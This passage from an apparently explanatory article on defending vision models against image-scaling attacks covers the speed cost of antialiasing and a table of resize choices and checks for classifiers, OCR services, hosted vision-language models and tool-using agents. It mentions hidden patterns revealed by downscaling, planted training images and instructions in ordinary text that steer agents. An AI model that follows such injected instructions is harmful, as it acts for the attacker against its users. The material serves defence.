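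Speed is a smaller obstacle to antialiasing than it may seem. Lohn warns that antialiasing can make resizing large images orders of magnitude slower because it has to read every pixel. But software normally has to decode the whole image anyway, and running the model often takes much longer than resizing. In the 2020 tests, even the repair filters were almost ten times faster than one pass through the VGG19 classifier.

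Robots and other real-time systems have less time for resizing. *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (2025), a paper on models that control robots, reports that a poorly written resize can take several milliseconds, while a good one takes less than 0.06 milliseconds on a desktop processor. It recommends setting the camera to a resolution close to the model's input, such as 240×320 for a 224×224 model. This also keeps β close to 1 and leaves little room for a hidden pattern.

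Published speed comparisons may not apply to a safe configuration. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026) turns antialiasing off in some of its crop-and-resize tests, so an operator who picks the fastest library from such a comparison should measure its speed again with antialiasing on.

### Choices for four kinds of system

The right combination depends on who controls the resize, whether a person looks at the image, and what a wrong answer can do.

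| System | Resize | Limits and checks | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size classifier | The antialiased version of the training kernel, or area scaling if accuracy holds; the random filter if the kernel can't change | Cap the upload size to keep β low; inspect training images after resizing | Ordinary adversarial examples, and planted images that nobody inspects |
| OCR service | Antialiased, at a size tested on real pages; tiles for small print; no median filter | Set a minimum text height; compare the text read at two sizes | Lost or misread small print |
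| Hosted VLM | One antialiased resize before upload, to a size the provider leaves unchanged | Show the user the exact file sent; reject further shrinking where the service allows it, and use tiles for large images | Undocumented overviews or changes by the provider |
| Agent with tools | As for the hosted VLM | Grant few permissions; require confirmation that names the action, the data and the recipient | Instructions in ordinary text, and users who approve without reading |
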